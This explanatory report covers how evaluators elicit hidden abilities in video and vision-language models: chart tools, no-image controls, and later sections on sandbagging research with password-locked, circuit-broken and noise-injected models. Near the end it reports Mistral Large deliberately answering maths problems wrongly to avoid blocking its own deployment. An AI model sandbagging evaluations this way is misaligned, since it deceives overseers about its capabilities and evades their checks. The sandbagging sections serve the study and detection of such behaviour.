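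Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ViDecide*, provide a better way to tell, using two puzzle games: FlowFree, where players join dots of the same colour without crossing lines, and Sokoban, where they push boxes onto targets. The researchers trained models on 10,000 puzzles from each game and counted a video as correct only if it reached the goal through legal moves alone. They judged the commercial generators a little more leniently, accepting minor errors and roundabout solutions.

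| Model | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, no extra training | 0% | 5% |
| Seedance 2.5, no extra training | 0% | 5% |
| Wan2.2-5B, no extra training | 0% | 0% |
| Wan2.2-5B, trained to draw the whole clip at once | 1.1% | 50.8% |
| Wan2.2-5B, trained to draw a frame at a time | 77.9% | 83.0% |
| Small network with no earlier training, trained to draw a frame at a time | 58.6% | 73.8% |

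The network in the last row had never seen a video before it trained on the puzzles, so it had no hidden ability to bring out, yet it scored fairly close to Wan2.2. Most of Wan2.2's score after training is therefore no evidence that it could already solve such puzzles. Earlier training on ordinary video may account for some of Wan2.2's lead, but so may its much larger size.

How a model generates the video also matters. Trained on the same examples, Wan2.2 learned almost nothing about FlowFree when it generated all the frames together, but solved most puzzles when each frame built on the ones before. This suggests that models that generate a whole clip at once have trouble with long chains of dependent moves. Mazes did not need such chains, and every method Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained solved more than 98% of them. Veo 3's success with mazes is therefore weak evidence that it reasons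 step by step.

The commercial generators' scores come from only 20 to 30 puzzles per test, and using realistic pictures might raise those scores. As of late 2026, changing the prompt or the picture has revealed large hidden abilities in video generators on short tasks, sometimes taking them from almost always failing to succeeding most of the time. There is no comparable evidence for long puzzles with strict rules, and the low scores there probably reflect a lack of ability more than a poor test.

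## Cropping, zooming and code: what image tools add to scores

Geirhos and colleagues got better answers from Veo 3.1 by changing the pictures they gave it. A vision-language model with image tools can crop and enlarge part of a picture itself, or write a short program that measures something in the image file. Such tools raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a difficult chart-reading test from 17% to 75%. Some of that gain may be ability that the ordinary test missed, and some may come from detail that reached the model only through the tools.

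### What shrinking a picture removes

Software often shrinks a picture before the visual encoder divides it into small squares, or patches, as happened to Vohra and Xu's drone photograph. If the software reduces a picture from width $W$ to width $w$, a detail $d$ pixels wide ends up with width

$$d' = d\,\frac{w}{W}$$

Suppose a chart 4,000 pixels wide, with gridlines 10 pixels apart, is shrunk to fit a limit of 1,600 pixels. The gridlines end up 4 pixels apart, so a patch 28 pixels wide covers seven of them. The encoder has to represent all seven, along with any curve that crosses them, in a single vector. Shrinking may also blend a faint line into the background.

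If the model receives only an 800-pixel-wide piece of the original, the software doesn't need to shrink it. The gridlines are 10 pixels apart again, so the model gets detail that the shrunken chart had lost. The software can also double the piece's width and height, putting the gridlines 20 pixels apart. Doubling adds no information, but it spreads the same detail over four times as many patches. A cropping tool often does both, so it is hard to tell whether the model needed new detail or an enlarged view of the detail it already had.

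### Reading a growth chart with tools

Surge AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, designed Chartography around charts that professionals use. These charts include survival curves from medicine, wind roses, which show how often the wind blows from each direction, and Sankey diagrams, which show flows as bands of different widths. Leading models scored around 90% on CharXiv, an older chart test, but none scored above 45% on Chartography when Surge AI introduced it.

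Someone who works with the relevant kind of chart wrote each of the 100 tasks, and other experts reviewed it. The writer supplied the answer, the steps leading to it and a range of acceptable answers based on how precisely a person can read the chart. In one task, the model has to find the height of a four-year-old girl at the 50th percentile. The answer is 100.5 cm, and answers from 100 to 101 cm count as correct.

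In its runs with tools, Anthropic gives Claude a cropping tool and a container, which is an isolated workspace holding the image file and standard programming libraries. A run on the growth chart might go like this:

1. The model looks at the whole chart. It can see the axes and a family of curves, but not exactly where the middle curve crosses the line for age four.
2. It asks the cropping tool for a rectangle around that crossing.
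3. The tool cuts the rectangle out of the image file, enlarges it and returns it as a new picture, which passes through the encoder as the first one did.
4. The model looks again and identifies the right curve and the nearest gridlines. If the rectangle left out the labels on the axis, it asks for another.
5. It answers, or first writes code to measure the crossing more precisely.

For the measurement, suppose the gridline for 100 cm is at pixel row 1,240, the one for 105 cm is at row 1,140, and the curve crosses at row 1,230. The height is then

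$$100 + 5 \times \frac{1240 - 1230}{1240 - 1140} = 100.5 \text{ cm}$$

The accepted range allows an error of half a centimetre, or 10 pixels in this file. If the model received the chart at a third of its size, the same error would be about 3 pixels, which is a small margin for judging the position by eye.

The model has to work out on its own where to zoom in, unlike in the purple bag experiment, so a correct answer is evidence that it can search a picture as well as read it.

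Image tools can't fix every kind of mistake that Surge AI found. In one Sankey diagram, every model identified the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it, which zooming in might have made visible. Another task was to size a stone apron that protects the ground below a pipe outlet. The flow from the pipe was below the range plotted on the chart, and engineers then use the curve's lowest plotted value. Most models extended the curve instead, and enlarging the chart would not have shown them the rule.

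### Scores with and without tools

Developers publish results like these in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 give these Chartography scores. Every run used thinking mode at the highest effort setting, so the gain comes from the tools. The last column shows the gain as a share of the points the model missed without tools.

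| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of missed points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% | 58.0 | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 | 76% |
| Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 47.6 | 75% |
| Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 | 76% |

Tools add fewer points for models that score higher without them. But they recovered about three quarters of the missed points for each of the three newer models, so they were no less useful to Fable 5.1, which had fewer missed points to recover, than to Opus 5.

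Extra thinking helps less than tools on these charts. Surge AI found that models often kept an early misreading through longer reasoning instead of correcting it, and that some models cost several times more per attempt without reading the charts any better. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 scored significantly higher with thinking and tools than with thinking alone, at the same or lower cost.

Zooming may account for most of the gain. *Zoom Tool Dramatically Boosts Vision Model Accuracy on Chartography Benchmark*, a second-hand account by 0dev, reports that Anthropic's developers used a zoom tool to raise Fable 5's score from 29% to 73% and Sonnet 5's from 13% to 44%. Fable 5's starting score is lower than in the system card, so the two experiments probably differed in other ways too. But if the figures are right, zooming alone produced almost as large a gain as the full set of tools.

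The newest models read the charts much better without tools than earlier ones did. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports a score of 73.4% without tools, close to what Opus 4.8 scored with them. Tools can therefore add at most 26.6 points, much less than the 43.6 points they added for Fable 5.1.

Other companies' models have improved in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol led with 45% when Surge AI introduced the test. The later leaderboard on Surge AI's *Chartography* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, again without tools. Close-ups also helped the Gemini models that Vohra and Xu tested, so their benefit isn't limited to Claude.

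Surge AI's scores for five Claude models differ from Anthropic's by one to four points, even though both use the same tasks and accepted ranges. Differences this small on the test therefore mean little, but the gains from tools are more than ten times as large.

### Tests where tools help in other ways

The gap doesn't always shrink as models improve. In BenchCAD, a model sees a machine part from several angles and writes a program that builds it. The score is the volume that the model's part shares with the real one, divided by the total volume that the two occupy together, so 1 is a perfect match. GDP.pdf asks questions about long professional documents, such as dosage tables and company filings, and scores the share of an expert's criteria that each answer meets. Anthropic and its earlier card give these results:

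| Model | BenchCAD without tools | BenchCAD with tools | GDP.pdf without tools | GDP.pdf with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 0.521 | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Fable 5 | 0.376 | 0.675 | 82.7% | 87.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 | 85.4% | 85.1% |

Tools raised Opus 4.8's score on BenchCAD by 0.244 and Opus 5's by 0.455. Opus 5 and Fable 5 score almost the same without tools, but Opus 5 scores far higher with them. The likely reason is that a model with tools can run its program, look at the part it has built, compare it with the pictures and correct mistakes. Opus 5 seems to do this better than Fable 5, and neither can do it in a test without tools.

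This kind of improvement is more useful than a high pass@k on the rolling-ball problems because the model can check its attempts against the pictures it already has of the correct part.

On GDP.pdf, tools raised Opus 4.8's score by 7.3 points and made no real difference to Fable 5.1's. Earlier results suggested a much larger benefit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 scored 72.7% in Anthropic's own set-up and 87.6% with programming tools, a gap of 14.9 points. Anthropic later found that its testing software had been unnecessarily cutting off documents longer than 100 pages, so it fixed the fault and ran the older models again. Fable 5's score without tools rose by 10 points while its score with tools hardly changed, which means the fault had accounted for about two thirds of the apparent benefit of tools. The score with tools presumably changed so little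 because a model with the whole file in its workspace could already open the missing pages itself.

BenchCAD also had two faults, which Anthropic corrected. The test's instructions swapped the positions of all four cameras, and its scoring program rejected some correct shapes from models such as GPT-5.5 because of how those models wrote them.

Comparisons between model generations are fair only if every model takes the same version of the test. In OSWorld 2.0, a model operates a computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The test's developers revised the tasks in August 2026, so Anthropic reran Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the new version and withdrew its earlier OSWorld figures. Without the reruns, part of Fable 5.1's lead might have come from the revision.

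### New detail or hidden ability?

Ge and colleagues enlarged only pixels that the model had already received, so they could separate the effect of a better view from the effect of new detail. Anthropic's scores don't separate these effects, because the model's workspace contains the image file, which can hold more detail than the encoder receives. A tester could add a third run in which the tools work only on a copy already shrunk to the encoder's input size. Any gain over the run without tools would show that the model could do more with the detail it already had.

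Fable 5.2's high score without tools suggests that many of the charts were legible as sent. Unless Anthropic also gave it larger images, it answered most of the questions from the same pixels that earlier models had misread. But this doesn't prove that the earlier models could have read those pixels in some other way. Fable 5.2 may have better vision, and tools may have partly made up for the older models' weaker vision.

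A gain from new detail still counts toward the elicitation gap if the budget allows the tester to send the original picture. The model could read the chart, but the picture in the test was too small. But the gain isn't evidence that the model failed to use information it had received, as the VLMs in Fu and colleagues' experiments did.

A model that can run code can replace a visual judgement with arithmetic, for example by writing a program that finds a curve's pixel row and converts it into centimetres. The model still has to recognise the right curve and write a correct program, so the answer is its own work. But its score is then a poor guide to how well it can judge distances by eye.

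### When a smaller picture works better

Shrinking a picture can't give an encoder new detail, so any improvement from shrinking must have another cause. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) made 112 pictures of ordinary scenes, such as city streets and lakes, each containing a hidden word or object. People can usually find it by squinting or looking from further away.

Eleven models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored at most 5.36% when the researchers asked what was in the picture and whether anything was hidden there. When the researchers then named the hidden word or object and asked whether it was present, no model got more than 10.71% right on either kind of picture. Telling the models to adjust the contrast or zoom in and out made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because they had no tool for doing either.

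The researchers then shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels. Every model now scored at least 91% on both words and objects, and o4-mini went from finding none of the hidden content to finding all of it.

Li and colleagues argue that repeated local detail in the large pictures obscures the overall pattern. A full-size picture produced about 1,000 nearly identical visual tokens, and a small one produced about 10. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a small picture has fewer tokens of every kind. Changing the brightness and contrast failed in nearly every case, but they report this for only one picture and five models.

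The software made each crop from the original image alone, so the necessary information must have been in the original. The researchers also left the models' weights unchanged, so the models could already recognise the words and objects.

But a tool can do part of the work without adding information. Someone who reads a secret message after software has decoded it, for example, hasn't shown that they can read the code. Shrinking a picture is a much weaker form of help, because the researchers could shrink every picture without knowing what was hidden in it, and the models still had to recognise the result. The experiment therefore shows that the models had a hidden ability to recognise the content at a suitable scale, but not that they could have found that scale themselves.

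When a model failed a direct question, the researchers allowed a follow-up that named the hidden content, so some of the successes on small pictures may have been the model simply agreeing with the question. Testing pictures with nothing hidden would have shown how often the models agreed wrongly. But the models rarely agreed when asked the same follow-up about full-size pictures, so this is unlikely to explain scores close to 100%.

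The pictures were also artificial, and the models are now old. A current model with programming tools could shrink such a picture itself, but it might not try to. Giving it the tools without a hint about scale would test whether it can find hidden content as well as recognise it.

### The model alone or the model with tools?

The main argument for including tools is that people use them. Anthropic chose its multimodal tests to reflect how professionals use models, and many of those uses involve tools. Anyone assessing whether a model could help with misuse, such as by interpreting figures from biology experiments, also has to assume that the user may have tools. If tools raise the score without raising the cost, as they did for Opus 5 on Chartography and BenchCAD, a test without them understates capability even within a tight budget.

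One reason to test a model without tools is that the score then depends less on what the tester built around it. Companies give their models different tools, so differences between scores obtained with tools partly reflect the tools. Results without tools are also more relevant to applications that send a picture once and need an immediate answer.

Whether models differ more with or without tools depends on the task. On Chartography, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are within 3.2 points of one another with tools but up to 13 points apart without them. Most of the improvement in how well the models read charts unaided is therefore not visible in the scores with tools. On BenchCAD, the large difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5 appears only when they have tools.

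Safeguards can also lower a model's score. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0 with the safeguards that ordinary users get, and scored a task as zero if the safeguards intervened. This fairly measures what users can expect, but it can understate what the model could do without the safeguards.

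## Tests that overstate what models see

Tests can also overstate what a model sees, because it may score well on questions that barely require the pictures. The simplest check is a no-image control, in which the tester removes the pictures and asks the same questions again. If the answers came from the pictures, the score should drop to about chance.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six well-known tests, three of them medical, with the images removed. The models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy. In a separate experiment with 200 questions about pictures that did not exist, models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, which the paper calls a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the number of a Texas licence plate.

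### How much of a score depends on the pictures

The *mirage score* is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them:

$$M = \frac{A_{\text{without}}}{A_{\text{with}}}$$

A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 0.75, and only 20 points of its accuracy depend on vision. The model may also be able to answer many of the other questions from the images, but the test can't show this because the text alone is enough. A high mirage score is therefore better evidence about the test than about the model's vision.

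The ratio also counts lucky guesses, which matters most for yes-or-no questions. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put such questions about medical images to seven VLMs. Accuracy was 76.2% with the right image and 54.4% with none, which gives a mirage score of 0.71. But guessing would score about 50%, so without an image the models lost roughly five sixths of their advantage over guessing. They remained confident when shown another patient's image, giving their chosen answer an average probability of 90%, slightly more than with the right image.

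Luck explains less of Asadi and colleagues' results. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 48% of the questions in MMMU-Pro without images, where guessing would give 25%, even though the test's makers had removed questions that language models could solve from text. Other results depended more on images than the averages suggest. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and 68.8% with them, so its mirage score was only 0.47. The images added 36.8 points, which contradicts the paper's statement that they always added less than the models scored without them.

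Newer models still score well above zero without images, even on harder questions. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and gel images. They had removed or rewritten any question they found answerable from the text alone. Average accuracy was 35.5% with images and 21.0% without. Models pointed out that evidence was missing and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of the runs without images, though the prompt did ask for an answer.

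### Beating radiologists without an X-ray

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images. They used 100,000 training questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, and removed the X-rays. On questions that were not in its training data, the model beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

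It could do this because the training and test questions shared patterns. Some findings are more common than others, and the wording of a question or its options can give away the answer. Asadi and colleagues also suspect that the language models that help write such tests introduce biases, but they did not determine which clues mattered. Unlike the model, the radiologists had not practised on 100,000 of the test's own questions, so the result is weak evidence of who is better at diagnosis.

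*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports patterns of this kind in two tests of spatial understanding. In VSI-Bench, which is based on videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench, 64 of the questions about which of two objects is closer include books, and books are the right answer to 60 of them.

A model can also answer from general knowledge, such as how tall refrigerators usually are. To separate this knowledge from patterns in the test itself, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on part of a test and scored it on the rest. The training added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench but made almost no difference on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images, so it probably relied mostly on what it already knew.

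### Telling a model to guess

In the main no-image runs, Asadi and colleagues did not tell the models that the images were missing. They then ran GPT-5.1 again, telling it that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two.

Neither run included images, so the instruction to guess had hidden some of the model's ability to answer from text. This is an elicitation gap, but in an ability the test was not meant to measure. Asadi and colleagues think that a model answering as if an image were present uses associations that it doesn't use when told to guess. They did not test this by examining the model's internals, and they compared the two prompts only on GPT-5.1. The instruction to guess also asked the model to explain its answer, which may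 have affected the score.

The wording of a no-image control therefore matters, because a tester who asks the model to guess may overestimate how much the test depends on vision.

### Removing the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. The tester gives every model in the comparison the questions without their images and removes each question that at least one model gets right. The tester can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, then remove the questions that model can answer. The models then answer the remaining questions with images.

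Without the optional step, B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three tests. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 68.8% to 23.2%.

Much of this removal could be due to luck. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^3 = 49\%$$

B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a perfect test, on which no model could do better than guess without the image.

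B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model in the comparison got wrong from the text alone, so the remaining questions are also unusually hard for those models. A model that uses the picture but still tends to give the answer it would choose from the text will score lower on them than on a fair sample. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Removing the questions that inflated the original score can therefore make the cleaned score understate how well a model sees.

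Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that cleaned scores are relative and apply only to the models used in the cleaning, and that the cleaned tests may still include questions with textual clues. They also report that the models' ranking changed on two of the three tests. But the models that swapped places finished within about two points of each other on roughly 400 to 500 questions, which is too close to rank them reliably.

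Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, mostly ones with predictable answers. For a model fine-tuned on similar questions, the difference between scores with and without video grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. As a check, they also removed the same number of questions at random, and the difference stayed at 12.4, so the filters had made the test depend more on vision.

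### Changing the picture instead

A no-image control does not always show how a model normally answers, because the model may behave differently without a picture. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), when given no X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a particular finding was present. Scoring those replies as wrong would make the model look completely dependent on the image.

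Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with another patient's. A model that reads X-rays should keep its answer if both patients have the finding, or neither does, and change it if only one does. Gemma-4-26B and two other vision-language models changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the finding differed, and 22% to 26% when it was the same. They were using the X-rays, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when they should have changed. Another model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" whatever X-ray it was given.

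Accuracy alone could not show this difference. In one part of the test, the finding was always present, and a language model that received no X-rays scored 91.8%, higher than any of the three VLMs that used them.

Other studies remove only some of the visual information. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Most models fell to chance without the photograph, but two of them lost only about three points when the researchers deleted a random three quarters of the visual tokens, so those two needed little of the photograph's detail.

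When Lan and colleagues blacked out an object's pixels, Qwen3-VL-32B still said the object was present 90% of the time, compared with 96% before. This is weak evidence that the model ignored the object, because the black area kept the object's outline. Blacking out a whole box around the object reduced the figure to 74%. The team also replaced objects with unrelated ones, and six models still reported the original object in 27% to 63% of cases. A recognisable outline is less likely to explain those answers, so the models were probably inferring the original object from the rest of the scene.

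Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the pictures in twelve tests step by step until the outlines of objects disappeared. Across three small open models, 29% to 48% of answers stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, one model's overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct. Some of the unchanged answers may have depended on colours or large shapes that survived the blur, so the result shows that they didn't require fine detail, but doesn't show that the model ignored the pictures.

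Different changes to a picture remove different kinds of evidence. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) also uses pictures cut into small squares and shuffled, which keeps the texture but destroys the layout, and similar-looking pictures with different right answers.

### Detecting answers that ignore the image

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) also tried to detect such answers from a model's internal vectors in *Mirage Probes*. They labelled an answer as a likely mirage if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image. They compared these with answers to questions where the model, given no image, said it could not tell. On closely matched pairs of questions, simple probes on the main internal vectors of two open models distinguished the two kinds of answer 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

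Accuracy rose to between 71% and 97% when the probe received the difference between the vectors with and without the image. The result is less impressive because the researchers had created the labels by comparing those same two runs. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false picture that the model represents internally, but they did not test this by changing the vectors to see whether the answers changed. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that the study also never tried a wrong image, and trains models to decline when the picture is blank or wrong.

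A separate program can catch some of these cases without reading the VLM's vectors. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) used a frozen visual encoder to check whether the picture matched the question before releasing an answer. The 14 VLMs they tested had mirage rates of 57% to 75%, and the check reduced this to 7.5%. The check is designed to catch blank or unrelated pictures, so it would not reveal that a model had ignored a relevant one.

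### Too high and too low at once

A model's score can overstate its ability on one version of a picture and understate it on another. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on classic optical illusions, such as two circles of equal size that look unequal because of the circles around them. They asked each question in two opposite ways and gave credit only if both answers were right. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the classic drawings but 4.5% on versions altered so that the usual answer was wrong.

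Sun and colleagues then removed the surrounding pattern that creates the illusion. On these plain drawings, GPT-5 scored 52.2% after the same kind of alteration. Its 91.7% on the original illusions overstated how well it compared shapes, because it had mostly recalled the known answer to a famous illusion. Its 4.5% on the altered illusions understated its vision, because it could often see such a difference without the illusion's pattern. Averaging the two scores gives 48%, which hides both errors. Weak vision was a larger part of the problem for Qwen models, so the cause varies by model.

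Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in counting. They used 197 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was ordinary, and the other was edited to change the count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. A test with only ordinary pictures would have overstated its ability to count from what it saw.

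But in about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a probe could read the correct count from one of its middle layers. The low score on edited pictures therefore understated what the model had encoded. To see whether the model could use this information, the researchers copied vectors from the run with the edited picture into the run with the ordinary one. Vectors from the late layers moved the model towards the edited count. Those from earlier layers had little effect, so the model was barely using the count in the middle layers.

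Scoring rules can also cause a test to understate what a model can do. Han and colleagues marked every refusal as wrong, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of their 1,116 questions. Its score understates what it could do on those questions, but still counts any correct answers it worked out from the text alone as successes on a visual test.

### Was the hidden ability visual?

An elicitation method can raise the score on a visual test by making the model better at guessing. Brown and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions produced the same way as those in VSI-Bench, then tested it with and without the videos.

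| Test condition | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With video | 36.7 | 57.1 | 20.4 |
| Without video | 25.9 | 44.7 | 18.8 |

Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that fine-tuning had brought out a hidden ability to understand space. But the model improved almost as much when it could not see the videos. The part of the gain that clearly needed vision is

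$$(57.1 - 36.7) - (44.7 - 25.9) = 1.6 \text{ points}$$

On the cleaned version of VSI-Bench, the same calculation gives 5.7 points. Both figures show that most of the gain is not evidence of better vision. They could still understate how much vision improved, because a model may learn to see an answer that it has also learned to guess.

The control has to be run on the elicited model or prompt as well as the original one. Before any training, a text-only model scored about 25%, roughly chance, on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, so a control run only at that stage would not have shown a difference between the two tests. Training on other questions from the same test added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

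The same problem affects gains from prompts. GPT-4o scored higher on MMMU-Pro when its instructions left room for reasoning. This is good evidence of a hidden ability to answer the questions, but part of the gain may have come from better reasoning from the text. Running both prompts without images would show how much of the gain remains when the model has only the text. Ge and colleagues' enlarged photographs are stronger evidence of hidden visual ability, because enlarging a random part of the picture almost never helped.

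## Tests of elicitation on models with a known hidden ability

When an elicitation method fails to raise a model's score, either the model lacks the ability or the method is too weak. Researchers can't be sure which with an ordinary model, so they train a model to hide an ability it is known to have, then test which methods recover that ability.

Much of this work is about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. A developer might train a model to sandbag to avoid regulation, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from testers. A model might also sandbag without such training, in pursuit of some other goal. In *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities when told to, but maintained their scores on tests of harmless capabilities.

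### How a locked model works

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced password-locked models as a way to test elicitation. They trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong answers without using the password.

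The password must not help with the task itself. In Greenblatt and colleagues' example of translating French words, asking a model to act as a professional translator can reveal an ability it already has, but putting a French dictionary in the prompt supplies the ability.

With the password, the tester can measure how much ability there is to recover. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, score a method by its recovery:

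$$R = \frac{S_{\text{elicited}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{unlocked}} - S_{\text{locked}}}$$

A method that changes nothing scores 0, and one that brings back the full ability scores 1. A score above 1 means the method did more than undo the lock, perhaps by teaching the model something.

### How few examples fine-tuning needs

Greenblatt and colleagues locked open language models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers. When the answers were long, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability.

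MMLU needed a few hundred examples, probably because a single-letter answer contains much less information about what the tester wants than a page of working does.

Fine-tuning on one kind of problem usually unlocked the models' ability on other kinds too, even when each kind had its own password. The quality of the examples mattered more. When the examples were answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their unlocked scores, however many examples they received. Fine-tuning may therefore miss part of a model's ability when the model is more capable than whoever writes the examples.

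Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write good answers but somebody can recognise them. It recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution for the training to reward.

These locks might be easy to open because the researchers added them to finished models. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch to apply simple functions to numbers, with the lock in place throughout training. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, but still few.

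### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues also tested models locked partly by "circuit breaking", which changes a model's internal vectors as well as its answers. Tan and colleagues report that steering, a latent intervention like those used on image generators, largely failed on these models.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared other methods on both kinds of lock. Each lock was applied to the base version of Mistral, an open language model, and to a version trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

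| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training a few attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

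Fine-tuning did much worse on the password locks than Greenblatt and colleagues' results would suggest, probably because it used fewer examples. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main experiments, all from MMLU, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds.

No method worked best in every test. Starting the reply with a phrase that commits the model to a correct answer worked very well on one circuit-broken model and poorly on the other. Solved examples were just as unpredictable on ordinary models told to underperform. Five examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27.3% to 73.0% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24.3% to 15.6%. A tester who tries one prompting method and sees no gain therefore has little evidence that the model lacks a hidden ability.

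### Adding noise to the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding small random numbers to a model's weights, a method that needs no examples of good answers. The noise should make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the ability.

The team tried about 100 noise strengths with five random seeds and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was 1.00 to 1.14 for models that were not sandbagging and 1.18 to 10.3 for models that were. A simple classifier given only this ratio told the two groups apart 96% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

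The ratio can exaggerate how much ability the noise recovers. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model with a ratio of 10.3 must have scored below 10% before the noise. A model that deliberately picks wrong answers can score that low on multiple choice, and noise that only made it guess at random would raise its score to about 25%.

This objection doesn't apply to the team's results on school mathematics, where the model has to produce a number. In one of those tests, nobody told Mistral Large to underperform, but it came across a note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, while two noisy copies got all 30 right. But the model explained in its written reasoning that it was answering wrongly to stay under the threshold, so a tester could have caught it by reading that.

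Noise worked less well in later tests. It recovered almost nothing from the locked models in the table above, and it had much less effect in the auditing games described below, where the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Tice and colleagues' honest models had ratios as high as 1.14, so a tester could not rely on a difference that small.

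### Scores below chance

A model's wrong answers can also reveal that it is hiding an ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use on people who may be faking an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions will score about as well as guessing, so someone who scores well below that must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them.

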